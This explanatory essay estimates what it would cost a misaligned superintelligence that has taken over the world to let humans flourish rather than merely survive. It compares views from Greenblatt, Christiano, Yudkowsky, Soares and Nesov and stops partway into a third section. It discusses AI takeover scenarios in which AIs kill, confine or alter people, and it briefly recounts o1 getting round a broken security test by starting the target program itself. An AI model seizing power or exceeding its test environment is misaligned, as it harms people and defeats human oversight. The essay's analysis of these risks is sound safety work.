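# What it would cost a ruling AI to let humans flourish, not merely survive

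## Levels of provision and how their cost is measured

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking and planning. It is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Writers on AI safety have argued for years over what a misaligned superintelligence would do with people if it took control of the world. Most of them focus on whether anyone would survive. Less has been written about what would happen if some or all people did survive, perhaps because the AI cared about them slightly, or because someone else gave it something in return for keeping them alive. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, defines a takeover as AIs seizing "effectively all power". People would then have only what the AI chose to give them, which might be food and a warm room, or might be the whole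 Earth. The question here is how much more of its resources the AI would have to use to provide the better outcome.

A custodian AI is an AI that holds all effective power and keeps humans alive, whatever its reasons. Subsistence means only food, air, water, warmth and basic medicine. Flourishing means subsistence plus community, freedom to move, varied activity, contact with nature and the chance to raise children. Someone can try to estimate the cost of each of these items, though philosophers would want a longer list.

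### Five levels of provision

Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people by what they would cost. Keeping them only as computer-run minds is cheapest, keeping their bodies alive costs more, and preserving the Earth costs more again. Two further possibilities turn up in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares grants that an AI might plausibly save people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners, and one reply mentions a habitat or retirement home for humans. Together these make five levels, running roughly from cheap to dear:

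1. Stored scans. The AI records people's brains and keeps the recordings without running them.
2. Running scanned minds. The AI runs the recordings on computers, and the scanned people (often called uploads) think and act in a simulated world.
3. Shelters. People keep their bodies and live in a sealed environment that supplies subsistence only. Outside the walls the AI does as it likes; in Greenblatt's example it may boil the oceans.
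4. Roomy habitats. These too are sealed and artificial, on a planet or in space, but they have room for ordinary human life.
5. An intact Earth. The AI leaves the oceans, the air and the living things in place, lets enough sunlight through, and keeps its own industry from overheating the planet.

This order of costs does not always hold, because an AI that ran a billion copies of every scanned mind could easily spend more on them than on a shelter. Scanning also requires technology that nobody has yet, and people disagree about whether it would save anyone. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection. Soares does not count it as survival if the AI builds an "optimized" imitation of humanity to suit its own tastes.

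The level of provision does not by itself determine whether people flourish. Stored scans cannot flourish, because nothing happens to a scan that isn't running. Running scans could have company, travel and work in their simulated world, and perhaps new minds to bring up, but this counts as flourishing only if they have experiences and simulated woods count as nature. By definition, people in a shelter do not flourish. Habitats and an intact Earth both allow everything on the list but don't guarantee it, since a custodian AI could preserve every forest and still forbid people to leave their towns or have children.

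### Marginal cost and opportunity cost

A woman spends $1,500 a year on food and vet care to keep her dog alive in the yard, and she is considering walking it for an hour every evening. The walks would require hardly any extra food, so their marginal cost in cash, the amount they add to her existing spending, is close to zero. But if she could have worked that hour for $20, the walks would cost her $7,300 a year in lost wages. Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up. If she would otherwise have spent the hour on the sofa, the same walks would cost her much less.

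For a custodian AI the marginal cost of flourishing is the same kind of subtraction:

marginal cost of flourishing = cost of flourishing − cost of subsistence

The extra resources an AI would need to let humans flourish depend on what it already plans to provide. If it plans only for shelters, it still needs nearly all the resources for a habitat. If it leaves the Earth intact for another reason, such as valuing the oceans, it has already set aside the space and the forests, and letting people walk about in them takes very little more. An estimate of the resources needed to keep humans alive is therefore little help in working out what it takes to keep them well, unless the starting level is known.

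Nearly all of the AI's costs are also opportunity costs, since it doesn't pay anyone for resources such as sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with collectors and leaves a gap so that daylight still reaches the Earth. The AI gives up whatever it would have done with that light. Delay is an opportunity cost too, and Greenblatt thinks the largest cost of sparing people is probably that the AI has to build its industry a little more slowly.

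### The totals

A resource share is a cost divided by a stated total, and the choice of total matters more than almost any other assumption. The smallest total in regular use is the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The International Astronomical Union (2015) sets standard values of 1,361 watts per square metre for sunlight at the Earth's distance and 6,378 kilometres for the Earth's radius at the equator. The planet blocks as much light as a flat disc of that radius:

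π × (6.378 × 10⁶ m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W

The Sun's total output is 3.828 × 10²⁶ W on the same standard, so the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it. Yudkowsky gets the same fraction from geometry alone, as the share of the sky that the Earth fills seen from the Sun.

Catching the other 99.99999995% would take a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures much or all of its light. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, notes that Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960, meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each on its own orbit, though many people since have pictured a solid shell. Wright explains that one problem with a shell is that the star's gravity exerts no net pull on a uniform sphere around it, so nothing would stop the sphere from drifting until it hit the star. A swarm can also start small. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson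 Sphere* (2021) calculates that collectors covering 4.8 × 10⁻¹² percent of the sphere around the Sun would match humanity's energy use in 2019. At the Earth's distance, that is about 13,500 square kilometres of perfectly efficient panels, an area about the size of Montenegro. Present plans are for satellites around the Earth instead. The News International's *Elon Musk, SpaceX eyes 1 million satellites for orbital data centers* (2026) describes a SpaceX proposal to put up to a million of them in low orbit.

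The largest total is the reachable universe, all the matter that probes launched from here could ever get to. It is limited because the expansion of space is speeding up, so nothing sent from here could ever catch up with sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years for a signal travelling at the speed of light. The region within that limit contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with a combined power output of roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ W. Astronomers can see much further. According to the chapter on the expanding universe in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one tiny patch of sky, are already beyond the limit.

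This section compares three quantities of power with each of these totals. The first is the heat given off by eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each. This is Yudkowsky's figure for keeping human bodies running, and it leaves out the energy lost in growing food.

| Power set aside | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output | Share of the reachable universe's starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
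| Body heat of 8 billion people, 8 × 10¹¹ W | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Humanity's energy use in 2019, about 1.8 × 10¹³ W | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| All sunlight striking the Earth, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The last column is less certain than the others. Ord notes that probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which would make every share in that column a thousand times larger. But stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%, so an AI that learned to use black holes would have far more energy than the starlight figure. The limit also assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap between the Sun and the reachable universe,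 which is twenty orders of magnitude.

### Mass

Power is only one of the things that people would use up. An intact Earth is also 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock and metal that the AI agrees not to mine. The planetary masses in IMCCE's *Numbers about the solar system III*, a table from the French institute that computes the motions of the planets, give these shares:

| Total | Mass (10²⁴ kg) | Earth's share |
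|---|---|---|
| The four rocky planets | 11.8 | 51% |
| All eight planets | 2,668 | 0.22% |
| The Sun | 1,988,900 | 0.0003% |

Using the same table, one person can say that sparing the Earth means giving up half of the available material and another can say it means giving up three parts in a million, because they make different assumptions about what the AI can build with. Jupiter and Saturn hold most of the planetary mass, but they consist mainly of hydrogen and helium, and solar collectors need solids. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, works out a partial swarm that would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity using 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 2% of the Earth's mass or two fifths of Mercury's. For an AI building at that stage, the relevant total is the mass of the rocky planets. An AI that can lift material out of the Sun, or fetch it from other stars,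 has less reason to care about the material in one planet.

### Heat and waiting

Waste heat is the heat that any use of energy finally releases, and in space the only lasting way to get rid of it is to radiate it away. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) bases a search for alien civilisations on the fact that, however a civilisation uses its starlight, it must release a significant part of the energy as heat, which telescopes can look for. Anyone living near a swarm of collectors would receive some of that heat too, so an AI could make the Earth harder to live on without taking anything from it. In Peters's design, which places the collectors at a little over twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the Earth warms by just under 3 °C.

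The discount rate is how much less an agent values something for each year it has to wait. At a rate r, something that arrives after t years is worth (1 − r)ᵗ times what it would be worth today. At 1% a year, it keeps 37% of its value after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. Much smaller rates still matter on cosmic timescales. Ord estimates that even a traveller at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. At a discount rate of one billionth a year, a galaxy that far away keeps only about a ten-trillionth of its value. An AI with any such rate would place little value on the largest total in the table and would care more about the share that people take of the nearer ones.

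### Three views of the cost

On one view, the extra cost of flourishing is negligible because even leaving the whole Earth alone would take a tiny share of the resources the AI will eventually own. Greenblatt and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who commented on Soares's post, both estimate that sparing people would take around a billionth of those resources or less. Yudkowsky accepts that the share is tiny but denies that the AI will therefore give it up, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault doesn't give $77 to whoever would like it. A third view is that the AI would have to give up resources early, when it has one planet to build from and perhaps rivals to outrun, and that these would then be a large part of everything it has.

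## The view that the extra cost is negligible

In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that an AI with no interest in people would kill them anyway, because it could use their atoms and sunlight for something else. In a 2023 comment on the post, Paul Christiano asked him to estimate how much more the AI would have if it did. Christiano's own guess was between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

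Christiano reaches this estimate by considering what the AI could gain by not sparing people. It could burn the biosphere for fuel and develop slightly faster, which he calls a rounding error. It could also stop guarding against people who might fight back, but he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Most of his estimate comes from the delay caused by keeping the Earth livable while the AI builds its industry, which he guesses is closer to a month than a year. A livable Earth would already give people more than a sealed room would, but Christiano only asks that it stay livable enough for them to survive.

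Christiano compares these shares with what people spend. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, or roughly a millionth of a cent per person. A billionth is $100,000 a year, which is one good salary. He points out that most societies would spend far more than $100 on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A village that spends $200 a year on offerings to a god most of its residents doubt is spending two trillionths of humanity's income.

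Christiano thinks that what happens to people depends on whether the AI cares about them at all, rather than on its resource needs, since "even tiny preferences one way or the other will dominate". A slight dislike of people would matter as much as a slight fondness for them. He puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than the resources needed to spare people.

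### An intact Earth and a whole star

In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the share of the AI's eventual resources that each level of provision in his ranking would take. Keeping people only as scanned minds might take about a trillionth, possibly less. Keeping their bodies alive would probably take well under a billionth, and he thinks even keeping the Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth.

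He doesn't estimate the difference in cost between a shelter and an intact Earth, but his figures put a ceiling on it. The extra cost of an intact Earth can't be greater than its whole cost, so if he is right it is under a billionth, however little the shelters cost. It could still be most of the total. If shelters cost a trillionth and the Earth costs a billionth, the extra is 99.9% of the Earth's cost.

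Almost all of that billionth comes from delay, because distant galaxies move out of the AI's reach while it waits. Land and sunlight account for hardly any of it, since the Earth's share of the reachable universe's starlight is around 10²⁰ times smaller than a billionth.

This is why Greenblatt can make a much more generous offer sound cheap. In a reply to a reader of his notes, he wrote that giving humans an entire star after a few decades would cost a negligible amount compared with the initial delay. He gave no figure, but the totals for the Sun and the reachable universe bear him out:

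3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 4 × 10⁴⁶ W ≈ 10⁻²⁰

That fraction is a hundred billion times smaller than a billionth. If eight billion people shared the output of a star like the Sun, each would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. That is more than anyone needs for a garden and a school. Greenblatt adds that this estimate holds for a patient AI with no special preference for resources close to the Earth.

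The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar point under Soares's post, which had described one possible future as humanity confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". Shulman replied that people with a small share of the resources needn't suffer either limit, because the AI could avoid both using few resources. If so, it could give people freedom to move and advanced medicine as well as food without giving up much.

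### Why a good life might come with survival

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, takes the argument furthest in his 2025 essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean that humanity survives but never gets more than a sliver of the reachable universe, which he thinks is a likely result of the current course of AI development. He also thinks life within that sliver would be good. In his view, losing the rest is the only harm people would have to suffer, because it is the only one that would take serious resources to put right.

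One of Nesov's reasons is that a superintelligence would be short of matter but not of knowledge. A hospital is expensive today partly because doctors train for a decade and drugs take years to develop. An AI that already knows how to cure a disease only has to supply the materials and energy. Nesov says that running humanity's affairs well would take only a fraction of the resources the AI had already set aside for humanity, so he sees no reason for it to do the job badly.

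His other reason is that a mature superintelligence would have no use for anything humans produce, so it would gain nothing from keeping them in bad conditions. Factory-farmed animals, by contrast, suffer as a side effect of producing something that people want, and Nesov thinks much the same was true of conquered populations.

This argument doesn't quite work, because crowding also saves space. Animal rescue centres have no use for the dogs they take in, but still keep them in kennels because land and staff cost money. Nesov would presumably reply that giving humans more space would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources.

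Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a version of this reply with numbers. They write about governments after a safe transition to superintelligence, so they have no custodian AI in mind, but the arithmetic carries over. They ask how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of it to give everyone $40,000 a year:

7.6 billion people × $40,000 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 × 10¹⁵

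This is 50 to 75 times the world economy of 2017, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the paper cites, expects doublings every year or even every month once machines can do what people do.

If the economy doubled every year, an AI that could afford only bare subsistence for people would soon be able to give them a comfortable life. Suppose subsistence costs $2,000 per person a year and a comfortable life costs $40,000, or 20 times as much. The economy would grow 20-fold in under four and a half years, so the AI could pay for the comfortable life by then without spending a larger share of its output on people. Dollars are a poor measure of some things people might need, though, such as a living ocean, which growth alone would not make easier to restore.

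Another argument is that cost would leave people in shelters only if the AI were willing to give up enough of its resources to shelter them but not enough for something better. On Greenblatt's figures, that range might run from a trillionth to a billionth of its resources. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would be willing to use more than a thousandth to keep humans alive, which is over a million times the top of that range. Such an AI could easily spare the resources needed to leave people the Earth.

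### Where the step fails

Greenblatt's 30% figure is for an AI that wants to keep humans *alive*. Suppose such an AI would give up a thousandth of everything it owns to keep eight billion people alive, but nothing for any other human good. It wouldn't spend even a trillionth on forests, because they would bring it no benefit. A low cost only helps if the AI, or somebody who trades with it, wants people to live well.

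Greenblatt allows for this, since the AI in his boiled-oceans example has an extremely small motive to keep people alive. It might improve the shelters as its industry grew, and he mentions such upgrades in his replies. But people would have lost the living world outside unless the AI had saved enough of it to rebuild.

Whether an AI that keeps humans alive would also let them flourish therefore depends on its motive. Greenblatt finds it reasonably plausible that an AI would respect the preferences of intelligent beings who already exist. Such an AI would have a reason to let people out, since hardly anyone wants to spend their life in a shelter. Nesov similarly compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which he thinks humans would not want to treat poorly if treating them decently took few resources and was safe. An AI that only wanted a collection of living humans would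 not have this reason to let them out.

Trade raises the same issue, because an AI paid to keep humans alive would provide what the buyer wanted. One reader suggested to Greenblatt that anyone who pays extra for living people rather than stored scans probably cares about their standard of living too. This seems right for a buyer who sympathises with people, but one who wants to study them might accept their being kept in captivity.

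Survival can also be a low standard. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* doesn't count it as killing if the AI lets everyone live out a normal lifespan and then lets human civilisation end. Those people would have no chance to raise children who could grow old. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. The later people might live very well, but this wouldn't help anyone alive today.

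### Calculations and guesses

Most of the figures behind this view are guesses, and the firmest ones concern the easiest questions.

| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: gain from killing people | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ of resources | Guess |
| Greenblatt: scanned minds only | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less | Guess |
| Greenblatt: bodies kept alive | Probably well under 10⁻⁹ | Guess, from a guessed delay |
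| Greenblatt: intact Earth | Probably under 10⁻⁹ | Guess, from a guessed delay |
| Greenblatt: one star, decades later | About 10⁻²⁰ of reachable starlight | Arithmetic on known totals |
| Bostrom and colleagues: $40,000 a year for everyone | 5% of an economy 50 to 75 times larger | Arithmetic on 2017 output |
| Nesov: good conditions within humanity's share | A fraction of that share | Argument without numbers |

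Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt shows how he converts a delay into a share of resources, and Greenblatt calls his own work "pretty low-effort notes". Their agreement isn't strong confirmation, since Greenblatt took part in the discussion under Soares's post and both men start from the same idea about delay. Still, their conclusion can hold even if their estimates are far off. If keeping Earth intact took a thousand times Greenblatt's ceiling, it would still take only a millionth of the AI's resources.

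### Patience, rivals and shares

The argument depends on the AI being patient. Greenblatt says that tiny motives may not be enough if a month's delay reduces the value of the outcome, as the AI judges it, by much more than one part in a million. Even with a discount rate of 1% a year, a month's delay reduces that value by about 800 parts in a million. But he argues that an impatient AI is less likely to take over, since much of the reward arrives late, and more likely to accept a deal from humans instead.

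Patience also protects people in a very different argument, from Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper models an AI that lives off the output of people who cannot escape its rule. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only part of this output, because taking more now would leave it less to take later. These people can live above subsistence because they are useful to the AI, whereas Nesov expects good treatment because people are not useful. Thompson's argument would no longer hold once machines could do everything people do at lower cost.

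The negligible-cost view also assumes that the AI has no serious rivals. An AI that rules alone can accept a month's delay and still gain nearly everything, but if it is fighting another AI, the same delay might lose it the war. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

Finally, the AI has to judge the loss as a share of what it owns. A billionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is 20 galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values with diminishing returns, where each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. An AI with values like these might hardly care about losing 20 galaxies out of 20 billion. But if it values every galaxy as much as the first, it gives up 20 galaxies' worth of whatever it wants, and that loss is the same size however many galaxies it has left.

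## The view that a tiny cost may still go unpaid

In his September 2024 post about the Sun, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't expect an AI to leave the Earth intact just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. The guesses put that share at less than a billionth of what the AI will eventually own. He was responding to effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Many of them say that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

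A gap in the AI's solar collectors big enough to keep the Earth lit would cost it 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. Yudkowsky puts the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, at $170 billion, and the same share of that is

$170 billion × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can easily afford to, though he might spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted the cookie. Yudkowsky argues that whether Arnault spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. Likewise, an AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would have slightly less of everything else it wanted, so it would leave one only if it wanted something that a sunlit Earth provides.

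An AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to support them, since a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth could power every human body. So the size of the solar system matters little whether the AI cares or not.

People might hope to buy the sunlight instead. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. But the law shows only that trading can be better than leaving the other country alone, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was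 no longer always worth the price of their hay. People would be in the same position if the AI could produce more with the Earth's sunlight than they could offer for it.

The argument also depends on the AI wanting all of the Sun's light, since an AI that needed only a few gigawatts would have no use for the Earth's share. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training AIs on harder problems, which he thinks makes them more persistent. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it print the answer. He also thinks that an AI with a hundred different wants would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy slightly better with more energy, which is enough to make it want all the light.

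Commenters under Yudkowsky's post offered a counterexample from the board game Go. Late in games it was sure to win, the program AlphaGo often wasted points, letting a lead of two and a half shrink to half a point, because its training rewarded a win by any margin equally. One commenter had heard that programs trained to win by as much as possible play far more aggressively. An AI whose goals can be fully met might likewise leave some sunlight unused. But AlphaGo never gave up points to help its opponent, and an AI with no use for the Earth's sunlight might still not bother to keep the oceans clean.

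### Arnault's charity and the other claimants

The post first appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, and several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of $170 billion and more than a million times $77. Anyone who predicted that a man this rich would give something to the poor would have been right.

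Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that Arnault won't pay for goals he doesn't have, not that Arnault has done no good. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates, who gives money away for his own purposes but still won't give it to you. If an AI gave away as large a share of its resources as Arnault does, that share could cover the Earth's sunlight a million times over, and people might still get none of it.

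Another reader thought the comparison was wrong because people would be asking to keep something they already have. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it up until it made $170 billion a year. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. The reader expects the real Arnault would agree, but accepts that a superintelligence might not. If an AI did respect what people already have, they would keep their towns, forests and families as well as their lives, so they would flourish as well as survive.

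The usual answer is that many others could ask for the same thing. At $77 each, Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, so he couldn't pay everyone alive. One commenter replied that the AI would have to preserve only one Earth, and that Arnault probably would spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another imagined a future AI, GPT-100, refusing humanity's request because if it preserved an Earth for humans, the GPT-99s would want one too, and then the GPT-98s. It might also be more impressed by the hominids who invented fire than by the people who built early language models. And humans had hardly been generous, since they set aside land for national parks mostly where it was cheap and for their own enjoyment.

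This answer works well against a stranger who writes to Arnault out of the blue, but less well against humanity because, as one reader pointed out, people already exist and the AI has to do something with them. The GPT-99s' claim to an Earth is only hypothetical until somebody proposes to build them one. The AI would also run short only if there were an enormous number of claimants. If a million of them each took a billionth of its resources, they would take a thousandth in total.

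Another reply is that an AI would also lose something by taking people's resources. One commenter noted that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but doesn't, because it would lose more than it gained. People would resist an AI that tried to take their atoms, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Others answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at almost no loss to itself, and would gain extra energy early enough to reach more of the universe. Whoever is right, the reply offers little reassurance about people already under a custodian AI, because they could hardly make the AI lose much by keeping them indoors.

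### Shares and absolute amounts

A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give up a slight share of its resources for them. The reader argued that even if the AI had to give up only one galaxy to preserve the Earth, that galaxy would contain something like a hundred billion stars, and the AI could do a great deal with them.

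The reader compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A taste for variety might lead them to buy other fruit too, but if apples were only their tenth favourite, they might still never buy one. On this view, an AI that slightly likes humans will devote no resources to them as long as there is something it likes more.

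Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant something different, a willingness to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, and to keep doing so after finding out how rich one is. He accepts that an AI might mildly prefer an intact Earth and still choose the galaxy, and that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans. But he points out that people often care about more than that. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

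A toy example shows how much depends on this. Suppose again that the price of letting humans flourish is 20 galaxies out of 20 billion. Let *g* be the number of galaxies it keeps for its own projects, and let *f* be 1 if humans flourish and 0 if they don't. Here are two possible utility functions, which are formulas for how much an AI values each outcome:

Linear AI: U = g + 5f

Proportional AI: U = ln(g) + 0.000001f

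The linear AI values human flourishing as much as five galaxies, but letting humans flourish would mean giving up 20, so it refuses. It would refuse even if it owned a trillion galaxies, because it would still lose 20 and gain the equivalent of five.

For the proportional AI, losing a billionth of its galaxies lowers ln(g) by about a billionth. It values human flourishing at a millionth, a thousand times as much, so it accepts the loss. It would sacrifice up to about 20,000 galaxies. If it owned only one solar system, it would sacrifice up to a millionth of that.

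Both of these AIs care about people a little, in the ordinary sense. Greenblatt says his argument doesn't assume diminishing returns. The logarithm is one way to get this result, and a firm rule against harming beings who already exist would be another.

His critic replied that caring in proportion to wealth describes some human behaviour well but fits AIs trained by reinforcement learning poorly, because they are rewarded for the results they get. Nobody has shown which kind of caring a superintelligence would have. AlphaGo and more aggressive Go programs suggest that it depends partly on what developers reward, though they aren't evidence about kindness.

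Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an AI with a small fixed budget, willing to pay $1 for your survival. A dollar would be enough while air and soil were free. In an economy that was taking the Earth apart, air, food and a protected place to live would be expensive manufactured goods, and the AI wouldn't buy them for you.

Greenblatt's critic also worried about long plans. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random, picking the options it likes more often. It might well choose to keep the Earth intact once, but if it had to make that choice in 50 separate decisions, with a 90% chance each time, the Earth would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting. Flourishing depends more on continued provision than a stored scan does, since a forest has to be spared every year. But a superintelligence would probably follow its plans more consistently, and for a consistent AI the number of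 decisions wouldn't matter.

### Matter as computer

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI with no interest in the physical world would want matter. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it could use matter and energy to build more computing hardware, cool its processors and launch probes to collect more of both.

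One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought matter would be too valuable for computing to leave in human use. The reader assumed that a minimally comfortable life would require at least 100 times a person's body weight in matter, or 8,000 kilograms for someone who weighs 80. Using a guess at how fast an advanced computer could run, the reader estimated that a computer made from that much matter could do in one second what all of today's computers would do in three billion years. The reader concluded that people would not survive a takeover except as scanned minds.

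That sounds like a lot to give up for one person's second of life. But the rest of the AI's matter would be just as powerful, and there is far more of it:

8 × 10⁹ people × 8,000 kg = 6.4 × 10¹³ kg

6.4 × 10¹³ kg ÷ 6 × 10²⁴ kg ≈ 10⁻¹¹ of the Earth's mass

If the AI turned the rest of the Earth into computers, it would lose about a third of a millisecond of computing a year by keeping eight billion people. The linear AI might still want that time, though the proportional AI would hardly notice the loss. So the power of future computers doesn't add a new reason to take people's matter, and the result still depends on whether the AI thinks in shares or in absolute amounts.

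Another reader pointed out that the argument would apply to human values too, so anyone who accepted it would have to conclude that, on reflection, they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt asked whether people who met aliens living happily on their own planet would turn them into computers against their will, or do anything as bad. He doubted it, but some readers disagreed. One expected humans to upload the aliens even if the aliens objected, because a simulation could hold far more of them.

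Eight tonnes is about the weight of a small lorry, far too little to include a forest. But the AI could give everyone a thousand times that much and still use only a hundred-millionth of the Earth's mass. Leaving the Earth intact would take far more, about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms per person, or almost 100 billion times the eight-tonne allowance. An AI that wants a lot of matter therefore has much more reason to move people into habitats than to keep those habitats cramped.

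### Cheap substitutes and altered people

Suppose the AI has a preference about people, and it is strong enough that the AI would spend the resources they need to flourish. People might still not flourish, because the AI could satisfy its preference with something that takes fewer resources. Similarly, a landlord who has promised his tenants a garden but doesn't care about gardens may lay plastic grass instead.

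One risk is that the AI doesn't need humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would value fascination. If one does, they think it "probably has better options" than people. An AI that wanted company or conversation could likewise build companions that suited it better than humans.

The AI might also keep humans but change them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a human conservationist. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive, if they had the technology. Their love of nature is real, but their other values affect what they would preserve. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it too, and Yudkowsky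 and Soares doubt that people would like the results. Soares similarly told Greenblatt that weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be what best satisfied those preferences.

Altering people could also save resources. Suppose the proportional AI counts people as flourishing whenever they are content and, as before, shelters take a trillionth of its resources while an intact Earth takes a billionth. It could keep everyone in shelters and alter their brains so that they never wanted to leave. If the alteration used almost no resources, this would save the AI 19.98 of the 20 galaxies. This would count as a complete success under its utility function, even though nobody would have a forest or anywhere to go.

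A slight respect for people as they are could be enough to stop the AI from altering them. Doing so would save only about a billionth of its resources, so it would leave them as they are if it put a weight of slightly more than a billionth on not altering them. That is about a thousandth of the weight it gives to their contentment. But it would have to value people as they are, and not only their contentment.

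Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to get that right. They consider an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. It might grant any wish within an energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might build people a small habitable world and satisfy their wishes for revenge as well as their wishes for love. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let their values change while nudging them towards ones it preferred. It might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Several of these AIs would spend more than enough resources for everyone to flourish.

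These are examples, not predictions. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that kills everyone is overwhelmingly more likely than any of the survival scenarios. The list also doesn't show how likely a good outcome is, because having many ways to fail doesn't make each of them as likely as success. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that developers are trying to build something that resembles a human mind in many ways, not picking at random from all possible minds. Another answered that developers grow AIs by a process they don't fully understand, and can only hope that good behaviour reflects good motives.

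Greenblatt finds it plausible that an AI would respect existing people's preferences. That would rule out most of the altered versions, because the AI could ask people how they wanted to live, and hardly anyone would ask for plastic grass or a paradise for worms. Asking wouldn't solve everything, since some people want revenge and a superintelligence could easily influence the answers.

Human kindness may also be a poor guide because its recipients can usually complain. One LessWrong commenter, in an earlier exchange about whether AIs might be slightly nice, argued that people learned over thousands of years to care for each other well, partly because those who were cared for badly pushed back. Dogs couldn't push back as people could, and even people who love dogs have wanted them to be prettier and more obedient. Under a custodian AI, humans would have no more power to object than the dogs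 did.

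## The view that the cost is large when it falls due

An AI that has just taken over owns only one planet's power stations and factories, and people need to eat that week. Comparing what people need with the resources of the reachable universe makes sense later, once the AI owns much of them. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion about whether AIs might be slightly nice, one writer argued that the share of its computing power an AI would have to use for people is highest at the very beginning, when humanity is largest relative to the AI, and concluded that the AI probably wouldn't bother.

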